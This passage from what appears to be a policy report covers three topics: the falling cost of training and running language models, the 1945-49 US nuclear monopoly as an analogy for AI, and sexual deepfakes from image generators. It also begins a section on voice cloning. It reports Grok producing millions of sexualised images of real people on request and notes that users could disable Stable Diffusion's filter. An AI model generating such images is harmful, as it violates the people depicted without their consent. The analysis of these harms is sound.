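| October 2025 | Karpathy's nanochat | 12 | $24 | $288 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 3.04 | $24 | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 2.02 | $24 | $48 |

All the later runs used one rented server with eight H100s, an Nvidia chip for data centres. Morales gives the hourly rates for 2019 and 2024 in *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) confirms that the $672 paid for training the full model of 1,558 million parameters. The 2025 cost is calculated from the 12 hours and the hourly rate that Willison reports in *nanochat* (2025). The last row comes from the project's own record, Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), which adds that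 using spare capacity on a cloud service can lower the price to about $15.

The even lower figure of $20 in 2024, which often appears in discussions of GPT-2, is the cost of reproducing its smallest version, with 124 million parameters (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Reproducing the full model cost over thirty times as much that summer.

From 2019 to January 2026, the training cost fell by a factor of nearly 600, or about 2.5 times a year. The rent for the machines fell from $256 an hour to $24, a factor of 11, and the training time fell by a factor of 55 because of faster chips and better software, training methods and data. In March 2026, switching to a different collection of text was alone enough to cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

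The comparison is inexact because the nanochat runs train a newer design to beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests, rather than rebuilding GPT-2. A model can match that score while differing in other ways. The reported costs also cover only the successful run, not the failed experiments before it. Still, it is hard to doubt that training a model with the ability OpenAI withheld as potentially dangerous now costs less than a pair of shoes. Karpathy compares talking to such a model to talking to a kindergartener.

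### The cost of running a model

Most attackers never train a model, so the cost of running one matters more to them. That cost can mean the price of a token, a completed task, or the necessary hardware, and these prices fall at different rates.

The token price has fallen fastest in the headlines. Epoch AI found that between April 2023 and March 2025 the price per token at a given level of performance fell by more than a factor of ten, with large differences between tasks. But nobody sets out to buy tokens. The price of a completed task is roughly

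cost per task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate.

Suppose the price falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens, but the newer model reasons at greater length and uses 100,000 tokens for a job that used to take 20,000. If both models succeed equally often, the cost of the job falls only by half, from 20 cents to 10. Buyers may also use more tokens because they are cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the coding-agent usage of OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently doubled roughly every month. That figure measures total spending, not the price of any one task, but it shows that spending doesn't necessarily fall when tokens get cheaper.

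*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by recording the cost of running whole benchmarks. The cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Real jobs may behave differently from benchmarks. AISI's cyber tests show that the price of completing a task can also drop abruptly when a cheap open-weight model becomes good enough to do it.

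Hardware is the last obstacle for someone who wants to run a model at home, where no company can monitor it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top-end gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, from July 2025, scored 53 on a composite index of general ability, on which OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 less than eight months before. The small Qwen model still trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, by 71% to 75%.

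Epoch thinks small models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. The finding is also over a year old and concerns general tests. It can't be applied directly to exploit-writing in 2026, where the leading open model, GLM-5.3, is far too large to run on a gaming card.

### How fast training costs fall

How quickly other developers can afford to train a model as good as last year's best depends partly on *algorithmic efficiency*, the reduction in computation needed for a given result, leaving aside cheaper chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay of February 2026, compares three well-known estimates. Epoch estimates that the computation needed for training halves every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 times a year. Gundlach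 and colleagues estimated about 3 times, using only open models, whose prices depend less on the seller's profit margin, and removing the effect of falling hardware prices.

Epoch's figure is for training a model and Gundlach's is for running one, so their agreement means less than it seems to. Other estimates are much higher, at about 6 times a year or even 16 to 60 times. The differences probably reflect what each estimate counts. A developer who is catching up can use better data, published methods and distillation from the stronger model, so the cost of repeating a result may fall much faster than the cost of achieving it first.

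Small models provide some evidence for the middle figure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed a public contest to train the smallest version of GPT-2 to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, which means training became about 6.5 times faster each year. METR cautions that progress on a model this small may differ greatly from progress on one with over 100 billion parameters.

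The longer record for the full GPT-2 shows a slower decline. If its training cost had fallen by 16 times a year since 2019, training it would now cost a small fraction of a cent. At 6 times a year it would cost about 15 cents, and at 3 times about $20. It actually cost $73 in January 2026, even with cheaper hardware. Karpathy thinks further savings are quite possible, and few people had a reason to optimise such an old model until recently. But the highest rates clearly did not hold for this model over seven years, and they are a poor basis for long forecasts.

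Whether the cost of reaching the same result falls by a factor of 3 or 6 each year makes a large difference within a few years. If a training run costs $100 million, a little less than Morales reports for GPT-4, and hardware prices stay constant, the same result costs $100 million ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years, where *r* is the yearly factor.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
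| 3 times a year | $100m | $33m | $11m | $3.7m |
| 6 times a year | $100m | $17m | $2.8m | $0.46m |

After three years at the lower rate, repeating the result would still require a medium-sized company or a well-funded research institute, while at the higher rate a small firm or a rich individual could pay for it. The cost would reach the Brown students' $50,000 after about seven years if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, and after a little over four if it fell by a factor of 6. Falling hardware prices would make all of this happen sooner, while salaries and failed experiments would delay it.

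These periods are much longer than the lag of several months for open-weight models. After half a year, the $100 million run would still cost $58 million at the lower rate and $41 million at the higher. Companies like Z.ai can therefore close the gap that soon only by spending heavily or taking shortcuts such as distillation. How fast the cost falls affects how many other developers could do the same a year or two later, and so how many people would have to agree to wait before releasing a model. In 2019 a handful of groups reproduced GPT-2 and kept it private, but then two students with donated computing released theirs.

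## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. Its monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The American government therefore had several years to prepare for the spread of a weapon whose effects were already known, compared with the few months society had with GPT-2 to prepare for harms that were still mostly forecasts.

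In September 1944, before the United States had built an atomic bomb, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science officials, advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe this memo in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to govern the bomb. The adaptation window was almost five years, counted from that advice to the Soviet test.

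### How long officials thought they had

Most American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb were too long, although this should have been fairly easy to forecast. The historian Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Americans had to consider only one rival and one technology, which they had already built themselves.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
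|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955, at a peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
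| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| US intelligence | July 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

Groves knew more about the project than anyone else, and his estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb were among the longest. He thought little of Soviet engineers, and the companies that had built his plants encouraged this view. War on the Rocks recounts that a Union Carbide executive expected the Soviets to take at least ten years to build a plant like the one that had enriched American uranium, including five to develop the fine barriers inside it. But many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and considered them perfectly capable.

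The official estimate became less accurate as analysts did more work. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that they began with a range of 1950 to 1953 and gradually settled on 1953. On 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, they repeated mid-1953 as the most probable date. They did so again on 20 September, three weeks after the test, according to Burr's (2009) collection of declassified documents.

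In June 1947, the analysts estimated that the Soviets had at best a small test reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to test a bomb, so the analysts put the absolute lower limit for a Soviet bomb at January 1950. The Soviets tested their first bomb four months before that date.

Gordin also points out that forecasters rarely specified what they meant by having the bomb, a problem that affects forecasts about AI too. Having the bomb could mean understanding the physics, running a reactor, testing one device, or owning a stockpile and the aircraft to deliver it. Many people agreed on "five years" while meaning different things, and some gave the same answer in 1945, 1947 and 1949.

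### Why the monopoly ended early

The Soviet test came 20 months after the target date that the Soviet government had set in 1946, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. Even so, several advantages that the Americans had not taken into account helped the Soviets finish.

The Soviet Union knew that a bomb would work, an advantage Steury calls incalculable. The American government also published the Smyth Report, an official account of its project, within a week of Hiroshima. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and set limits on what people could discuss in public. He also believed, wrongly, that the report would be of little use to Moscow. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian.

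Spies inside the American project supplied much more detail, and Burr estimates that they saved the Soviets a year or two. Espionage explains only part of the official error. Without it, the test would have come in 1950 or 1951, close to what Szilard, Bethe and Seitz had predicted and still well before the official estimate of mid-1953.

Stalin's priorities explain more of the speed of the Soviet programme. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria and turned a small research effort into a crash programme. Gordin argues that Groves had correctly identified the obstacles, including damaged industry, scarce uranium and an impoverished population. But Groves had judged what the Soviet economy could manage under normal circumstances, whereas Stalin could take factories from occupied Europe and sacrifice civilian needs without fearing unrest.

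The Americans had also tried to deny the Soviets uranium. A joint trust with Britain bought up foreign supplies, and in a December letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) reported that the trust's countries controlled 97% of the output of countries then producing uranium. This hampered the Soviets, who had to use ore containing as little as 1% or 2% uranium, while the best American supplies contained 50% or more. But the 97% figure covered only current output, not uranium still in the ground, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

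The analysts had a strong clue. From late 1946, a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was producing very pure calcium, which the Soviets could use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. The analysts kept their estimate despite the shipping records, because they concluded from pre-war geological surveys that the Soviets could not have enough ore to sustain such a programme.

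### The attempt at international control

The most ambitious proposal for using the interval was to end national control of the bomb before a second country had one. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority published a plan written largely by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants. The consultants thought that inspections alone could not stop a government from cheating. Under their plan, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. It would spread the plants among several countries so that none would have a large head start if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages.

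A technical weakness of the plan was its proposal to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that the fuel would still produce power but would be hard to use in a bomb. Scientists soon objected, and the method has never worked as hoped.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. The Baruch Plan of June 1946 kept the outline of the earlier report but added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, starting with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones within three months. His proposal kept the veto.

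The order of disarmament and inspection mattered much more than the veto, though most of the public argument was about the veto. If a country broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others could threaten war whatever the Security Council's rules said. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace told Truman that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to reveal both while the United States kept its bombs and made more. Gromyko's proposal would have required the Americans to disarm before they could check that nobody else was arming.

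Zaidi and Dafoe describe a further dilemma that better drafting could not have solved. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet programme. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the approval worthless.

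### Diplomatic pressure and preventive war

American officials also hoped that the monopoly would make Stalin more accommodating. They were disappointed as early as September 1945, at a meeting of foreign ministers in London. According to Holloway, the bomb made Stalin cautious about starting a war but also stubborn in negotiations, because he feared that a concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. The most open use of the bomb in diplomacy came in July 1948, when Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Berlin crisis, although the aircraft could not carry atomic bombs without modification.

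The arsenal behind these gestures was small. Zaidi and Dafoe give rough totals of fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that even an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. American planners expected that the Soviet army would still overrun Western Europe and that the allies would then have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa.

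Some people wanted to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before it had a bomb. They reasoned that a war with a few crude bombs might prevent a later one in which both sides had hydrogen bombs, as Quester explains in *Nuclear monopoly*. Blackwell's review of the book, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, lists Groves, Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among the advocates. Russell was prepared to carry out the threat because he expected a one-sided nuclear war to kill far fewer people than a general one.

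The idea of attacking first influenced American planning but never became policy. According to Gentile, leaders often spoke of it only cryptically because it offended a strong national ideal. Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. He also doubts that victory would have solved the problem permanently, because any other country could still have built a bomb later and the United States would have needed to keep enforcing its monopoly.

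### Preparations that came late

The United States had one useful defence, a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests, partly ready when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Dwight Eisenhower, the army's chief of staff, had ordered the air force to build it in 1947. By the spring of 1949 the air force was running an interim version, using aircraft with filters that caught radioactive dust. On 3 September one of these aircraft picked up traces of the Soviet explosion, and Truman announced it on the 23rd. The Soviet government had hoped to keep the test secret while it built a stockpile.

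The system was good at confirming that the monopoly had ended, but it could not give advance warning. That was the job of intelligence analysts, who gave it little attention. Of the roughly 80 estimates their office wrote between 1946 and 1949, Steury found none devoted to the Soviet bomb.

The United States made other preparations only after the shock of the Soviet test. In January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. In April, a government paper, NSC 68, called for a rapid build-up of conventional and nuclear forces, which seemed unrealistic until the Korean War broke out in June. Truman created a federal civil defence agency only in December 1950, more than a year after the test. The Soviet Union, which expected an American air offensive, had meanwhile strengthened its air defences.

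The delay did less damage than it might have, because one test did not give Stalin the ability to destroy American cities. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. If the dangerous capability is being able to launch a large attack on the United States, the country had several more years to prepare after the monopoly ended. Much of the American preparation took place in those years.

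### Whether the lead was squandered

People who think the United States wasted its monopoly disagree about what it should have done instead. Some think it should have offered to share control earlier. Stimson at first regarded the bomb as a "master card" in diplomacy, but after Hiroshima he changed his mind and pressed for international control. Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), a blog essay, claims that his approach might well have produced an agreement. The historian Shane Maddock lends this view some support by suggesting that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe are less sure of Baruch's motives, but they agree that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for show. Overconfidence contributed to this, because many officials expected the monopoly to last for years and so thought compromise less urgent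 than it was.

Advocates of preventive war thought the United States was wrong to leave the bomb unused. Their case depends on an overwhelming advantage that the Joint Chiefs' committee did not find in 1949. A larger arsenal might have changed the committee's conclusion, but the government would have had to build one in peacetime for a war it was unwilling to start.

The main objection to the first view is that Stalin would have refused any agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. A diplomat's recollection is weak evidence, but Stalin's conduct supports it. His crash programme was already under way when the negotiations began, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Vladislav Zubok, a historian of Soviet policy, speculates that Stalin's successors might have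 been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that Truman and Baruch would not compromise either.

Defenders of American policy can also argue that the monopoly kept the peace. Holloway credits the bomb with giving the United States the confidence to commit to defending Western Europe through NATO in April 1949. It is much harder to establish whether the monopoly prevented a Soviet attack, since American analysts at the time thought an attack unlikely anyway.

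The Korean War is a partial test of whether the monopoly restrained Stalin, because if it did, he should have become bolder once it ended. Burr thinks he did, and that having the bomb encouraged him to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China. He points out that on 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test, the Soviet leadership told North Korea not to attack, and that Stalin changed his mind only in January 1950. By then the Soviets had produced enough plutonium for just three bombs, including the one they had tested. The dates fit Holloway's explanation better, so Korea is weak evidence that the monopoly had deterred Stalin.

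"Squandered" is therefore too strong a word for the diplomacy and the decision not to attack, because it is doubtful that different diplomacy or an attack would have worked. The word fits the intelligence effort much better. The government had years of warning and good evidence from the calcium shipments, yet its analysts expected the Soviet bomb four years later than it came. A correct forecast probably would not have stopped Stalin, but it could have led the government to make its 1950 decisions sooner.

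### How far the comparison with AI goes

Zaidi and Dafoe studied this period for lessons about AI. They conclude that governments can take radical proposals seriously when a technology frightens them enough, but that support for them is fragile, and secrecy and domestic politics easily spoil negotiations. They caution that the monopoly is a single case and that a few accidents could have changed it. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post on controlling superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology.

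These lessons apply best to rivalry between states at the frontier. If the United States and China negotiated limits on their most advanced systems, they would face Baruch's problem of who discloses or gives up what first. Verification would probably be harder, because private companies develop AI in many places and training runs, unlike nuclear tests, leave no radioactive dust to detect. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons add much less value once a country can retaliate after any attack, and they see no such plateau for AI.

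The comparison is much weaker for the spread of a fixed capability to criminals and terrorists. American officials worried about one government, which they could watch, bargain with and threaten in return. Deterrence works poorly against thousands of anonymous people who have downloaded a model. But defenders can repair a software flaw before attackers find it, while nothing in the 1940s could have made a city safe from an atomic bomb.

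The bomb also never became cheap, unlike the one Toner imagines when she compares uranium with computing power. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that the Soviet project cost more than the American one, even with the help of spies. Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, France until 1960 and China until 1964. According to Gordin, no country has since built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. By contrast, two students copied GPT-2 within months, and its training cost later fell almost a thousandfold. The four-year nuclear monopoly is therefore no reason to expect a similarly long lag for AI.

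The uranium controls slowed the Soviet bomb project, but they also made American analysts so confident that the analysts dismissed evidence of its progress. Governments that restrict AI chips could make the same mistake if they judge a rival's abilities by the number of chips it is supposed to have instead of testing the models it releases.

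## Image generators and sexual deepfakes

The American lead in nuclear weapons lasted four years, while OpenAI's lead in image generation lasted about four months. On 13 April 2022 the company published its paper on DALL-E 2, a model that turned a written description into a realistic picture. On 22 August the start-up Stability AI published the weights of a comparable model, Stable Diffusion. People soon used it to make pornography, including pictures of real people who had not agreed to it. (A *deepfake* is a realistic fake picture, video or recording of a real person.)

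Society had far more than four months of warning about sexual deepfakes. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the technology's popularity to 2017, when face-swapped videos began to spread. Soon after Stable Diffusion came out, MIT researchers Casper, Christoffersen and Yew cited an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that almost all of them showed women. Counted from 2017, the adaptation window was about five years, roughly as long as the one before the Soviet bomb.

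### From a guarded model to a free one

Before launching DALL·E 2, OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, and they advised it to start with trusted users only. About 400 people had access at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* describes how the company removed the most explicit pictures from the training data and tried to stop the model from producing the faces of real people. In May, OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 new users a week. Jang's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that the company had asked early users not to share realistic faces. In July, OpenAI released a paid version at $15 for 115 images.

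These safeguards seem to have worked. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive material. But OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible and had published many details of its method. OpenAI warned in its own risk document that the demonstration could lead others to invest in similar technology.

Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion to more than a thousand researchers in August, and someone leaked the weights a few days before the public release. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a filter for unwanted images whose settings users could change, and a licence that made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically. Casper and colleagues point out that users could also switch the filter off. Anyone whose graphics card had the required 6.9 gigabytes of memory could run the model without paying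 for each image.

The lag between OpenAI's paper and the public release of Stable Diffusion was 131 days. For sexual deepfakes, though, the tools built on Stable Diffusion mattered at least as much as the model itself. One of them, DreamBooth, could fine-tune the model to depict a particular person from three to five photographs, whereas older methods needed many more pictures, more time or more skill. "Nudify" websites, which turn a photograph into a fake nude, require no skill and no graphics card. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes one where the first few images are free and a user needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait. Hobbyists could therefore make sexual deepfakes in 2022, but many other people could not until these services were easy to find.

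### What the counts of harm can show

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, has monitored AI-generated material since early 2023. Its figures for 2025 include three very different growth rates.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI images and videos | about 7,040 (calculated) | 8,029 | 14% |
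| AI videos alone | 13 | 3,440 | 26,362% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | 154% |

The first row comes from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), the second from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) and the third from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). If the first two rows use the same definitions, the number of still images fell by about a third. This doesn't necessarily mean that offenders made fewer, because the IWF identified the material from user reports (Desmarais, *Infinite violations*, 2026). The rise in videos is too large to explain that way, and the most likely explanation is that video generators became good enough. The AI-generated videos were also more extreme, with 65% in the most serious legal category,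 compared with 43% of videos made without AI (Jacques, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

None of these figures measures how much material exists. Investigators find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic images from photographs, so the count may miss more synthetic images as generators improve. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images of all kinds in 2025, over 600 times the number of reports that contained realistic AI material.

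The largest known episode involved adults and didn't depend on open weights. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days.

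The campaign group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted and used software to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, counted as sexualised. Applying that share to all the images gives the 3 million. The estimate of 23,000 images of children must rest on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone could therefore make it wrong by a fifth in either direction, and the software's age estimates could add a larger error.

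The group's definition was also broad and included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the researchers did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, or establish who had consented. The study is good evidence of how fast one popular service can produce such images, but not of how many victims there were.

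An audit by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation comes closer to counting victims, though only among politicians. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's women. That total includes search results for pages whose images may have disappeared or never existed. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, or about 3% of the women in the Parliament. They also found the names and portraits of 22 members on pages that linked directly to a nudify tool. This kind of search would miss fakes that classmates share in private chats, so the audit doesn't show how common the abuse is in schools.

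### When the legal duties arrived

Websites reacted first. Soon after Stable Diffusion came out, Reddit banned several forums for AI-generated pornography under its existing rules on intimate images. Some American states already had laws, including Virginia, which had extended its law on intimate images to faked ones in 2019. The main federal and European legal duties came much later.

| Legal duty | In force from | Time since Stable Diffusion's release |
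|---|---|---|
| US: nobody may knowingly publish such images | 19 May 2025 | 2 years 9 months |
| US: platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a request | 19 May 2026 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU: new AI generators must mark their output | 2 August 2026 | 3 years 11 months |
| EU: ban on AI systems that make such images; older generators must mark their output | 2 December 2026 | 4 years 3 months |

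In the United States, the Take It Down Act covers both real and synthetic intimate images. It gave platforms a year to set up a removal process and also requires them to remove known identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation.

The EU's ban applies to the tools themselves. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or one that makes child abuse material. The ban on supplying such a system applies if making this material is its purpose. It also applies if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

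That last condition is difficult to apply to open-weight models. Switching off a filter, as users of Stable Diffusion could, hardly seems a significant modification, but fine-tuning a model on photographs of a neighbour might be one. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

### Why the law came so late

For most of the four years, legislators were not working on a ban. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 to revise its AI law did not contain one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. After the outrage over Grok, the Council and the Parliament each added one in March 2026. They reached agreement in May, and the ban began to apply in December, about nine months after they had added it.

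The victims had little power to get action sooner. Most were women, each dealing separately with an image that someone else had made, often anonymously. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2022 that police had told some victims to "go offline", and that politicians paid more attention to faked news, which threatened people like themselves. Shultz and colleagues criticise European rules for relying on victims to find and report the images, whereas the IWF has the job of looking for child abuse material.

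No company had to take responsibility for the whole problem. OpenAI had made its own service fairly safe, but its risk report barely discussed what would happen if others copied the model. Stability AI passed responsibility to its users. The EU's strictest duties applied to the largest platforms, though most of the harm occurred on small sites, often outside Europe. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the issue.

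Protecting free speech made these laws harder to draft. Most sexual imagery of adults is legal, and a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. A law therefore has to define consent, realism and identifiability, and keep other nudity legal. The speed of the EU's negotiations in 2026 suggests that this drafting accounts for months of the delay, not years.

The copies of Stable Diffusion already on people's computers explain even less of the delay. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they could at any time have acted against commercial nudify sites and required platforms to remove images. The copies better explain why late laws achieve less than early ones would have.

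Casper and colleagues thought that AI generators for such content were probably inevitable, but that a later arrival would have given regulation a better chance of keeping up. One reader replied under their essay that legislation and law enforcement should deal with the harm, without holding the technology back. The following four years weaken the case for relying on the law to act quickly, and also the case that a few more months would have made a large difference. A delay would have spared some victims while it lasted, but legislators who waited for a scandal before acting would probably have acted later too.

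### Whether the measures work

The first evidence on the EU ban is discouraging. Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026) reports how Agora tested ten of the most popular nudify sites with a realistic AI-generated photograph. All ten accepted the picture, and five produced a nude for free. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, mostly with a box to tick. Nine of the ten were still online when the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide traffic, so even a perfect EU block would leave most of their traffic intact.

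Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, also found most of the biggest sites accessible in at least two EU countries. He wrote the article with Benjamin Shultz, who also worked on Agora's audit of politicians, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. A test on the first day shows only that most operators had not left before the ban began, and is little evidence of what effect enforcement will have.

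Enforcement has started slowly, however. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators 15 months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover, but for small companies it is the lower of the two. A site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most €70,000.

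Pressure on larger companies looks more promising. Eight of the ten sites let users log in with a Google account, all ten used the internet company Cloudflare, and at least five accepted payment through firms such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day of the ban the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services. X also restricted Grok's image feature on 14 January, about two weeks after the surge began. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes, however, that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in images.

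The US criminal ban had been in force for seven months when the Grok surge began. It evidently did not prevent the surge, though many of the pictures showed people in bikinis, which the law may not have covered. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the removal duty, said in *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that it was monitoring platforms and investigating violations, but this does not show how many images have been removed. The duty also begins only after a victim has found an image. Someone with a nudify tool can make a new image in seconds, and because it is not an identical copy, it needs a new removal request.

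Provenance marks, the machine-readable labels that the EU now requires in AI output, could help investigators tell a synthetic child from a real one who needs rescuing, and help platforms detect fakes automatically. But a person running an old open-weight model can leave the mark out, so its absence doesn't prove that a picture is real. Marks also do little for a woman whose colleagues have seen a sexual deepfake of her, because it can humiliate her even when they know it is fake.

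## Voice cloning

The lag was shorter for voice cloning than the four months between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a system that could speak any text in a stranger's voice from a three-second recording. Microsoft did not release it, but around the same time the start-up ElevenLabs opened a public test version of its own voice service, which later sold instant voice clones for as little as $5 a month.

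The fixed capability here is using a few seconds of recording to produce new speech in a person's voice that listeners mistake for that person. Anyone with a payment card could buy something close to it about as soon as the research appeared. The adaptation window was therefore near zero, and all of the defence time counted as exposure.

### From a research paper to a monthly subscription

VALL-E had predecessors. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a paper on whether a voice can identify a person, cites a 2022 system that also worked from a short recording. Microsoft's paper, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), reported that VALL-E sounded more like the speaker and significantly more natural than the best earlier system.

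VALL-E works much like a text model, but it predicts codes that represent speech instead of words. A program called a codec compresses speech into a sequence of these codes. The researchers trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English speech to predict the codes from a text and a short sample of someone talking. One model predicts the coarse codes one after another, a second fills in the detail, and the codec turns the result back into sound. The copy keeps the speaker's emotion and the background noise of the sample. VALL-E needs no retraining to copy a new speaker.

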